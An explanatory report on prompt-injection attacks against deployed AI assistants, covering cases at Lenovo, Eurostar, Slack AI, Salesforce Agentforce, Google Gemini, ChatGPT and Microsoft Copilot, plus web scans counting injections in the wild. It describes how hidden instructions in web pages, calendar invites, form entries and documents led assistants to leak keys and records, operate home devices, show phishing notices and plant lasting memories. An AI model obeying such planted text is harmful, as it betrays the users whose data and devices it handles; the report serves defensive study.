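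Some companies no longer try to hide their prompts. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's consumer apps and xAI publishes those for Grok, according to mldangelo, a developer who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models by attacking them. Some customer-service deployers are less open, and less careful about what their prompts include. At the 2026 hacking conference DEF CON 34, Akdag, in *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, reported extracting the complete system prompt of a live support chatbot, along with descriptions of its internal tools and infrastructure. Akdag had permission to test the chatbot and didn't need an account. A description of internal tools is more useful to an attacker than a codename because it shows what is worth attacking next. A deployer may have commercial reasons to keep a prompt private, but should write it assuming that strangers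 will read it.

### Old web flaws at Lenovo and Eurostar

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews described a more serious failure in Lena, the assistant that answered customers' product questions on Lenovo's website. Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that a single message could make Lena produce a reply containing working web code. Lenovo's systems stored the reply without removing the code. When a human support agent later opened the conversation, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the agent's session cookie to the researchers.

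A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps someone logged in to a website. Anyone who steals it can use the account without a username or password. The researchers warned that an attacker with a support agent's cookie could enter Lenovo's support system and perhaps read customers' current and past chats. They thought the attacker might also be able to run commands on the company's machines, but they did not try this.

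Researchers demonstrated this flaw and reported it privately to Lenovo. The company said that it assessed the risk and corrected the flaw after learning of it, and that the report had let it do so "without putting our customers at risk". It is unclear whether anyone else had found the flaw earlier, according to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot*.

Security staff call this kind of flaw cross-site scripting, and it is much older than chatbots. A website displays an outsider's text without removing any code in it, and the next visitor's browser runs that code. Programmers have long known to clean whatever a visitor types. Lenovo also needed to clean its chatbot's output, since a visitor could dictate it. The attack began with the model following malicious instructions, but ordinary output filtering would have stopped it. Lenovo could fix the filtering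 completely, which it could not do for the model's tendency to follow such instructions.

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the continent, had a similar bug in a website chatbot with much less access. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot under Eurostar's published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and the firm published the findings on 22 December 2025. The bot answered general enquiries. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that it had no access to other systems and that customer data was protected by a login.

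*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four weaknesses that Donald found in the chatbot. It had a guardrail, a filter that blocks disallowed content before it reaches the model, but Eurostar's server checked only the newest message in a conversation and trusted the rest. Once past the filter, Donald used prompt injection to obtain the model's name and its system prompt. He could also make the bot's answers include web code, which ran in his own browser. Finally, the server did not properly verify the identifiers attached to conversations and messages, so one visitor's code might have appeared in another visitor's chat. Donald did not test this, and he saw no other user's data.

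Mldangelo objects that most of this is not a vulnerability, because a vulnerability requires crossing a security boundary and showing some harm. Steering a help bot that has no tools or private data crosses no boundary, and code that runs only in the attacker's own browser harms nobody else. Mldangelo accepts that the failure to clean the bot's output is a bug, though a minor one as demonstrated, and says it would have been serious if the code had run in a support agent's console.

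That is what happened at Lenovo, so the distinction is useful. But it is a little unfair to Donald, who had conceded that the issues "weren't desperately serious" and worried mainly about what would follow if Eurostar let the bot handle bookings or accounts. A filter that checks one message and trusts the others is broken even if it doesn't yet protect anything valuable. Lenovo and Eurostar were not unusual. *Wild Chatbots*, a university study of customer-service chatbot plug-ins by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, identified thousands of websites using plug-ins with serious vulnerabilities.

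### How Eurostar handled the report

Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar's address for vulnerability reports on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, but got no reply. On 7 July, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the researchers used LinkedIn to reach Eurostar's head of security, who directed them to the reporting programme they had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme, and it told the researchers it had no record of their report.

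The researchers say a Eurostar security executive also suggested that their persistence could look like blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that they had made none. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email and said it had dealt with some of the issues.

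It is unclear whether Eurostar fixed all the flaws. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether the company "even fully fixed every issue". Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service and that it had promptly addressed any issues from early testing. That is difficult to reconcile with a report that sat unread for nearly a month. The lapse caused Eurostar no reported harm because the bot could do so little. But the company's reporting address was also a control, and it failed when Eurostar overlooked the first email and then outsourced the programme without keeping track of the report. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the same way.

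### Chatbots that could send email and open accounts

Many newer support bots can look up a bill, change a customer's details or email a transcript of the conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing such bots and presented the results at DEF CON 34. He earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. His findings are demonstrations, with no known victims.

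*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that one company's chatbot let a researcher send a phishing email from the company's real support address, so the recipient would have had little reason to doubt it. Other chatbots accepted him when he impersonated a customer. In some instances he could also read the chatbot's reply, which would give an attacker that customer's confidential data. In another case, he gave his real identity and still received someone else's profile.

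Some of the more dramatic examples in their account seem to be hypothetical. One involves a $4,200 refund from a company with a placeholder name, and there is no sign that anyone received the money. The writers don't name the companies whose bots sent the email or disclosed the profile, and the only detail they give about the companies' responses is the total that De Ceukelaire earned. That total reflects what companies would pay to learn of the flaws rather than the losses the flaws would have caused, but it does suggest that the companies took the reports more seriously than Eurostar took Donald's.

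In most of these cases, the control that failed was an identity check. The bot had permission to send an email or open an account, but nothing reliably verified who was asking. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, concludes that a chatbot with no injection problem could still be misused this way. Heaton's consultancy sells reviews of such systems, but the point is sound, and it means De Ceukelaire's results are only partly evidence about prompt injection. A well-worded message got the bot to attempt an action, but the action succeeded on someone else's account because the identity check was missing.

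Human approval would not necessarily have helped. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire warn that a staff member who approves a bot's drafts becomes a second target, because an attacker who can influence what that person sees may get a harmful action approved. Meta conceded that people confirm warnings without reading them, but this problem is harder because even a careful reader could be misled. A later section traces the causes of an actual breach, rather than a demonstration, involving Instagram's support system.

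### Did harm grow with what the chatbot could do?

The harm broadly depended on what each chatbot could do. The Chevrolet and DPD bots could do little more than produce text, and their deployers suffered some ridicule. Microsoft's chatbot revealed the wording of its instructions. The bots that De Ceukelaire tested could send email and open accounts, and their flaws exposed other people's data.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. The pranks caused real but trivial losses, whereas researchers showed that the graver harms were possible without causing them. Skill might also explain some of the difference, since Beauchamp spent ten minutes playing with DPD's bot, while De Ceukelaire finds flaws professionally. Publicity also distorts the sample, because pranksters are more likely than thieves to post screenshots of what they did.

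In two of the cases, the bot had very little to disclose, which suggests that skill and effort don't fully explain what attackers obtain. Pranksters made more than 3,000 attempts on the Chevrolet bot, some persisting for hours, but according to Fullpath they never obtained any dealership data. Donald, a professional, got past Eurostar's filter and largely controlled the model, but obtained only its name and its instructions.

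Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, is the exception. It was there to answer product questions, and a list of its permissions would probably have looked harmless. Its answers were dangerous because they also reached the browser of a support agent who could read customers' chats. To assess how much harm a chatbot could do, a deployer therefore has to check where its output goes as well as which tools it has. Eurostar's page also ran code from its chatbot's answers, but Donald's own browser is the only one known to have run it.

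## What has gone wrong when assistants read hostile emails, documents and web pages?

In an indirect injection, the user has usually asked for something routine, such as a summary of a web page or a list of the week's meetings. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Since August 2024, researchers have carried out similar attacks on assistants from Slack, Salesforce, Google, OpenAI and, again, Microsoft. All of these were demonstrations with no known victims.

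### A private key in Slack

Slack is a workplace messaging service that divides conversations into channels. Anyone in a company's workspace can read a public channel, but only invited members can read a private one. Slack AI answers an employee's questions by searching messages the employee can read, including those in public channels they have never joined.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could exploit that search. The security company's researchers posted an injected instruction in a public channel that had no other members. A test user kept an API key, a code that lets software use a protected service, in a private channel. When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the search put both messages into the context, and Slack AI followed the instruction. Its answer looked like an error message with a link for logging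 in again. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker's server. In a second demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a manager's messages and got a link to a phishing page, a fake page that collects passwords or other details.

Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer. It cited the attacker's message in the second demonstration, but in the first it cited only the user's own private channel, so a victim who checked the source would have found nothing wrong.

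PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and on 19 August it replied that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in the first video was in a public channel that every member could search. Slack seems to have confused the attacker's public message with the key, which was not public. PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said it had no evidence "at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data. The patch came quickly, six days after the report, but the publicity probably did more to prompt it than the report did.

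The two companies also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. PromptArmor wrote that attackers could steal anything a user put in a private channel, while Slack wrote of "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack had the better case at the time. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* points out that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace and a click from the victim. But on the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI began to read uploaded files. An outsider might then have needed only to get a hostile document to an employee who would upload it. PromptArmor had finished testing by then and described this attack as likely, but had not demonstrated it. Salesforce, which owns Slack, did not answer SC Media's question about it.

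### A web form and an expired address at Salesforce

A year later, researchers found a flaw that attackers could exploit without an account in Agentforce, Salesforce's own platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce also have Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts an enquiry form on their website and files each submission as a possible sale. Anyone on the internet can therefore add text to the customer database.

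Researchers at Noma Security submitted an enquiry containing an injected instruction, in an attack they named ForcedLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the text stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce a question that led it to process the enquiry. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction. It had access to customers' contact details, information about pending sales and internal communications.

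The attack had to send the data to a destination that Salesforce's software would accept. Salesforce blocked web domains that weren't on its trusted list, but the registration of one listed domain had expired. Noma said the domain had "become available for purchase, creating a trusted exfiltration channel", as quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The domain cost $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

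This policy gap is of the lapsed kind and is easy to miss. Software still enforced the rule, but an address on the approved list had changed owners. The entry looked the same as before, so Salesforce could have discovered the change only by checking the domain's registration. EchoLeak's researchers had also sent data out through an approved site, but that site still belonged to Microsoft.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later and released a fix on 8 September, and the details became public on 25 September. The company took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses to which its agents can send data.

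Those changes closed the outbound channel but did not stop an agent from obeying an instruction in a sales enquiry. They also left existing enquiries in place, which is presumably why Infosecurity Magazine advised customers to search their records for suspicious submissions. There are no reports that anyone used the flaw against a real company.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar, email and documents, and operate other apps and home devices. In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, presented 14 attacks that used these abilities. Their study, *Invitation Is All You Need*, covered Gemini on the web, Gemini's phone apps and Google Assistant.

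The researchers usually hid the malicious instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, though an email's subject line or a shared document's name also worked. When a test user asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read the title. In different versions of the attack, it then deleted events, opened an apartment's windows, turned on the boiler, switched off the lights, or started a video call that showed the user. One version revealed the user's location through the phone's browser. The researchers also list email theft as an outcome, but their detailed example covers only the theft of subject lines.

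The windows case is the most useful one for anyone deciding what an assistant may do, because it shows that least privilege has to apply to the assistant as a whole. The part of Gemini that reads calendars can't control windows, but it shares a context with the part that controls home devices, so text that one reads can lead the other to act. The researchers call this "automatic agent invocation". A deployer who reviewed each component's permissions separately would have missed this risk, because the calendar reader looks harmless and the device controller never touches outside content.

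The assistant also acted some time after it read the hostile text. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes a demonstration in which Gemini summarised the user's calendar, and the windows opened only after the user thanked it. A check for strange behaviour during the summary would have found none.

Google received the report on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google says it had deployed them to all users before the researchers went public in August, less than six months after the report. Gemini now asks users to confirm risky actions, such as those involving devices or more than one app. Google also improved its removal of suspicious links, added a classifier to detect injected instructions, and reran the original attacks with many variations to test the defences.

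In a statement that Nassi and colleagues reproduce, Google calls the attack scenarios "theoretical". The word doesn't fit well, because the researchers carried out the attacks on Google's live products, though nobody is known to have been harmed by them. The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical, using a framework adapted from a car security standard, and estimated that Google's changes reduced the risks to between very low and medium. Both ratings need some caution because they depend on the researchers' judgement of how likely each attack was.

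Asking for confirmation should work well against the window attack, because a person who has just asked about meetings will wonder why Gemini wants to open a window. It can still fail in the way Ayoub and De Ceukelaire warned about. For example, in BrowserOS, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, a summary of an ordinary-looking article could persuade the user to approve an authorisation request that served the attacker (The Hacker News, 2026). The developers have since patched the flaw.

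### Fake alerts in ChatGPT's summaries

A summary can also deceive a user even when the assistant cannot take actions. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, demonstrated this with ChatGPT. The researchers added an instruction to a web page, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then added a false notice about the user's account with a link to a site the researchers controlled. The attack worked on a software project's page and on an ordinary page the researchers had built. Permiso stresses that the fault was not in Firefox, which only passed the page to ChatGPT.

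In another version, the answer displayed a QR code, so that a user who scanned it would continue on a phone, away from the security software on an office computer. ChatGPT's website also fetched images from outside servers automatically, which let the attacker learn the user's internet address, browser type and when the answer appeared.

This gave the attacker very little compared with the other cases. Permiso did not show that a page could extract a user's files or past conversations. Serious harm would require the user to believe the notice, follow the link and enter a password. Permiso argues that people will be more willing to do so because the notice appears in an answer from ChatGPT rather than on an unfamiliar website. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the notice fooled anyone.

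Permiso had reported a similar weakness in March, when it found that a hostile email could alter Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. Permiso considers the web version worse because companies filter email and train staff to distrust it, whereas a user only has to visit a page. This contrast is a little overstated, since Permiso also notes that browsers and company security products can flag suspicious links.

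OpenAI handled the report less smoothly than Google had handled the calendar attacks. Permiso reported the flaw through OpenAI's disclosure programme on 29 April 2026, and the next day the programme marked the report "Not Reproducible" for lack of detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which the programme classified first as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May, Permiso asked again for a discussion of the wider effects. OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the flaw when eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* covered the story. If the second report was a duplicate, OpenAI knew of the flaw before Permiso reported it.

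Slack and OpenAI both received evidence of a working attack and at first concluded that there was nothing to fix. Part of the difficulty may be that a language model does not respond identically every time. An attack that works for the researcher may therefore fail for the employee who checks it, and security teams are used to bugs that behave the same way each time.

### Why deleting the document does not undo the damage

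In all of these cases, the user could end the attack by removing the hostile message, enquiry, invitation or page, but that no longer works once the assistant has saved the instruction to its memory.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot using a document about Albert Einstein. In Chang and colleagues' account, the user asked for a summary and received a proper one. After the user's next reply, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction to its memory. In later conversations on other topics, the saved instruction affected answers that contained the user's secrets.

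Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's account of the research, explains that this flaw was part of a chain. Another flaw, in how Copilot displayed previews, let an attacker send data out, and together they created a lasting back door. According to daily.dev's *DEF CON Copirate 365 Talk*, a single compromise would have let an attacker collect emails, passwords and other sensitive data from any future conversation with Copilot. Microsoft patched all the flaws in early 2026, one of which is catalogued as CVE-2026-24299.

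Deleting the document about Einstein would not have removed Copilot's note, which, like the saved rule about invoices, no longer depended on its source. Microsoft's software stores the note separately and supplies it to the model in later conversations. After the deletion, a scan of the user's remaining files would find nothing hostile.

The user would have to find the note and delete it. This is harder if, as daily.dev reports, Copilot saved memories automatically and kept no audit log of what it saved, when and from which source. Without such a log, an investigator might recognise a suspicious note but could not tell which document had produced it or how many conversations it had affected. Deleting the note would prevent further leaks but would not recover data the attacker already had.

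In August 2026 the security company Varonis reported a similar weakness in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's version for consumers. *CoSnitch*, its report, describes three flaws. If a user opened a link from an attacker, Copilot immediately carried out a request the attacker had written. That request could gather data from the user's connected apps, such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive, and send it out by having Copilot fetch web addresses. Separately, a hostile web page could place instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis writes that the first flaw required "no user action", but the victim still had to open the link.

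PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* adds that the planted memory reportedly survived a password change, the ending of all sessions and the re-enrolment of the user's device. These are the usual steps after an account break-in, but they work by shutting out an intruder who holds a stolen password or cookie, and the intruder in this attack holds neither. A support team could follow its normal procedure, declare the account clean and leave the attacker's instruction in place. PointGuard AI notes that public reports did not claim the flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that companies use.

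Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives the example of a shared document that contains an instruction to steal the user's schedule. The assistant does nothing when it first reads the document, but days later something the user writes in an unrelated conversation triggers the instruction. The assistant then updates its memory, and the attacker receives every change to the schedule from then on. Deleting the document after the first conversation might not prevent this. Microsoft therefore now runs its injection classifiers on each memory as the assistant writes it, as well as on incoming documents.

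That is a sensible place for a check, since one bad note can affect any number of later conversations. But the check is a classifier's estimate, and a harmful memory may look ordinary. A note that the user prefers a certain supplier could be a real preference or an advertisement, and no one could tell which from the wording.

### How much do demonstrations prove?

The table lists the six main cases by the date they became public. None has a known victim.

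| Case | Entry point | What the assistant could reach | What researchers showed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Message in a public channel | User's private messages | Link that would send out an API key | Patch after 6 days, on the day of publication |
| Gemini, August 2025 | Invitation, email or shared document | Calendar, email, home devices, phone apps | Windows opened, events deleted, video call started | Fixes before publication, in under 6 months |
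| ForcedLeak (Salesforce), September 2025 | Public web form | Customer records | Route for records to leave through an expired trusted domain | Fix after 6 weeks |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot memory, May 2026 | Document | Saved memory and later conversations | Lasting instruction that leaked data | Patches in early 2026 |
| ChatGPT summaries, May 2026 | Web page | Its own answer; limited browser details | False account notice with a link | No fix apparent a month after the first report |
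| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal), August 2026 | Link or web page | Connected email, files and calendar; saved memory | Data sent out; lasting instruction | Catalogued as CVE-2026-24301 |

A single successful attack on a live product is enough to show that the product's defences did not stop that attack on that day. Nassi and colleagues also wanted to refute the belief that attacks on AI systems require expensive equipment or inside knowledge of the model, and they did so with text in an invitation.

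These demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would succeed in ordinary use. PromptArmor wrote that Slack AI had "a high likelihood" of following a malicious instruction, but neither PromptArmor nor Permiso published an attack success rate. The researchers also played both attacker and victim. In the Slack case, they wrote the hostile message, stored the key and asked the question that brought the two together. A real attacker has to guess what someone will ask and then wait for it, but can send thousands of invitations and needs only a few of them to work.

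ForcedLeak's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 reflects how much harm the flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it, not how likely anyone is to try. Commercial interests may also bias the accounts of these flaws. PromptArmor, Permiso, Noma and Varonis sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, while the assistants' vendors have equally good reasons to describe a flaw as limited or theoretical.

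The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Slack made its statement a day after the flaw became public, which left little time for an investigation, and Slack AI had not always cited the message responsible. Copilot kept no audit log of its memories. Someone whose data leaked through either product might never have found out. Still, such flaws appeared in widely used products over two years without one confirmed theft among these cases, which is some reason to think criminals had easier methods.

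Across these cases, different researchers found the same weakness in products from four companies (counting Slack as part of Salesforce). The fixes mostly blocked a particular route for sending data out or added a check, and the published flaws are unlikely to be the only ones.

There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory of what attackers want. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports "numerous real-world attempts" of the kind it traced to 31 companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons. These attempts were aimed at self-promotion, not at passwords or anyone's windows, and had no confirmed effect. Such an attack needs no channel for sending data out, and the victim would have little chance of noticing it.

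## How common are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Researchers have searched the public web for injected instructions, and Microsoft has looked for them in email links. There seems to be no similar public count for the contents of inboxes, shared documents or workplace chat, where several of the demonstrations in the previous section began. Almost all the cases in the published counts are attempts with no known effect.

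### A count of the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running a detection model on that many pages would have cost too much, so they looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, which they had taken from earlier research and published attacks and then varied.

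The search produced 27,860 matches, but many were not attacks, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups of similar cases, by whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted or described one. They counted 12,075 injections, fewer than half of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

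A small number of site owners account for most of that figure. They put 81 per cent of the injections on their own sites, across 7,491 pages but only 179 hosts. Most of the rest were in material that platforms publish for other people, such as job advertisements. The rarest case was the one in the kettle example, where a stranger leaves an instruction on somebody else's site. Comments and other user posts contained 220 injections on 127 pages, or roughly one page in ten million.

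Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection then. The count therefore mostly reflects accumulated injections rather than new attempts in October 2025.

These rates are low for an ordinary user. An assistant that opened fifty random pages a day would reach an affected page about once in seven years, and probably less often in practice, since the 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than the rest. But a company that collected 100 million pages in bulk would get about 800 with injections.

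### What the instructions were for

To study what injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added cases from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. These added cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched their phrases. One instance can have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

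| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Make an AI system produce nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Make an AI visitor reveal itself |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Replace the task for no evident reason |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promote a product or obtain a good review |
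| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal a system prompt or a secret |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot identification as defensive. However, most of the disruptive instructions seem to be aimed at software that copies web pages in bulk, and a site owner may see spoiling the copy as defence too. Half of all the hosts in the combined set carry small variations of a single template, so the number of people behind these instructions could be much smaller than the number of sites.

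Attempts to steal information were very rare. Of the 13 found, nine asked for a system prompt, which a deployer should not treat as a secret anyway, and four asked for other hidden information. Another 157 instances contained commands meant to cause damage, such as deleting a database. The researchers also found 48 that promoted a job candidate, so David C's example of a CV with an instruction to the recruiter's software has real counterparts. There is no evidence that any of them got someone an interview.

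### Whether models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether language models would follow the instructions. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, with one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's underlying code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 results by hand.

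The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Plain text had the highest attack success rate, averaging 3.9 per cent across all the models and reaching 8 per cent for small ones. The three forms that kept the page's structure had rates between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. About 87 per cent of the injections the researchers had collected were in places a human visitor would not see. The researchers think a page's structure helps the model recognise this, and that converting the page to plain text makes the instruction look like any other sentence.

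Part of the difference arises because page code and server responses are long, and some models could not take in so much text. About 20 per cent of the runs on page code and 26 per cent of those on server responses ended in an error, which is not evidence that the model resisted the attack. But leaving out the failed runs raises the attack success rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent, so most of the gap remains.

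These rates are a poor guide to how a finished product would behave. The researchers tested a single task with no tools, and without the filters or system prompt that a deployer might add. The injections were also mostly fixed text written for any AI system that read the page, whereas Aim's researchers designed EchoLeak for one product after months of study. A low rate for generic injections is weak evidence of how often a targeted attack would succeed. In six runs, the model's output identified the injection but still followed it, so a warning in an answer does not prove that an attack failed.

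### Google's scan, and attempts at fraud

Google published a similar scan, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of what they found was pranks, self-promotion, notices telling AI systems to stay away, and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page.

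A small number of injections were meant to steal data or destroy files. Some contained instructions for an assistant to collect credentials and email them to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work, and it saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Many of those who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

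Google also found that cases in its malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the clearest published sign of a trend, but the evidence is limited. Google gave no number of cases, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It repeated the scan on several releases of the archive but published only this comparison, and three months is a short time for telling growth from ordinary variation.

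Accounts also differ in what they call "malicious". Google uses the word in its headings only for theft and destruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also includes search manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems off a site, which would cover a blogger who injects an instruction to turn crawlers away.

The same article says researchers at the security company Forcepoint found attempts at financial fraud. One web page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, along with instructions for any AI agent able to make payments. Another was written to direct agents to a donation link. Neither attempt is reported to have obtained any money.

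Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and took it as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of repetition, with 54 templates covering 95 per cent of their instances, but they say their data do not show coordination. Their reading is safer, because people often copy jokes and website notices from one another. Even so, criminal interest may be growing. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. This is evidence of intent, but not of how often attacks have succeeded.

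### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email, which the web scans could not cover. They found the 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies this way. All the companies were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor.

Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, which their makers advertise as a way to build a website's "presence in AI memory". A marketing department can therefore use them without knowing anything about prompt injection, and may not think of the practice as an attack. Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but it does not give the number of links it reviewed, so nobody can calculate a rate. It also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases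 it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot.

The web counts can also miss injections because of the phrases used to find them. Microsoft's published examples ask an assistant to remember a company as a good source, without telling it to disregard anything, so a search for phrases about overriding earlier instructions would probably miss most of them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases describe that kind of attack, so the figure partly reflects what they looked for.

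### How OWASP ranked the risk first

The web scans count attempts, whereas OWASP (2026) tried to take account of what had gone wrong. Earlier editions of its list of risks for language-model applications relied on practitioners' judgement, but the 2026 edition also used records of thousands of incidents.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explained the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders wanted a large disagreement between the data and the vote to be able to move a risk up or down, but did not want a single unusual year of data to overrule the practitioners.

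Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the leading risk, but that it would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone.

The weights do not fully explain how prompt injection stayed first. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the data fully agreed about the second-placed risk, the disclosure of sensitive information. If both ranked disclosure second and OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, disclosure would have scored 2. Prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus one quarter of 11) and lost first place. OWASP must therefore have used something more detailed than ranks, such as the size of each risk's lead in the vote, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

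OWASP discounts the low count because of what Invicti reports as the "defense effect". Organisations work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. This is plausible but difficult to test, because a high count would have been evidence of a serious risk, and OWASP treats a low one as evidence of a serious risk that people are containing. Organisations also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet leaks appear in the records about as often as the voters expected. Figures for blocked attacks would support OWASP's explanation much better.

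How databases classify cases could also explain the low count. OWASP's categories include both causes and results. EchoLeak began with prompt injection and exposed sensitive information, so someone who had to choose one category could reasonably have picked either. Vulnerability databases tend to file a flaw under the fault in the code. Lenovo's flaw could appear there as cross-site scripting, with no sign that an injected instruction had produced the malicious code. If this happens often, the databases undercount prompt injection, however good or bad the defences are.

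Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Misinformation ranked low in the practitioners' vote but high in the incident data. Anyone who knows the subject can recognise a false answer and report it, but the victim of a hidden instruction may see only an ordinary summary.

### Why the counts may be too low or too high

The web scans miss some injections. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including most social media, and contains no private email or company documents. A hostile site could also show an injection only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page. Searching for known phrases will miss unfamiliar wording, many other languages and text inside images. For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

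The scans do not cover direct injections, because people type those into private conversations. Fullpath reported more than 3,000 attempts on the Chevrolet chatbot in one weekend, a quarter of the number that Khodayari and colleagues found in 1.2 billion pages. Most of the Chevrolet attempts were probably jokes, but they suggest how much activity only deployers can see. Deployers who discover an attack may also have no duty to tell anyone.

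Other problems make the counts too high. A notice written to make an AI crawler abandon its task fits the definition of prompt injection, since the crawler's operator did not authorise it, but few people would call it an attack. Pranks inflate the totals in the same way. Vulnerability databases also include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak. If EchoLeak is in OWASP's collection, one of the 7,714 "incidents" there is a researcher's demonstration.

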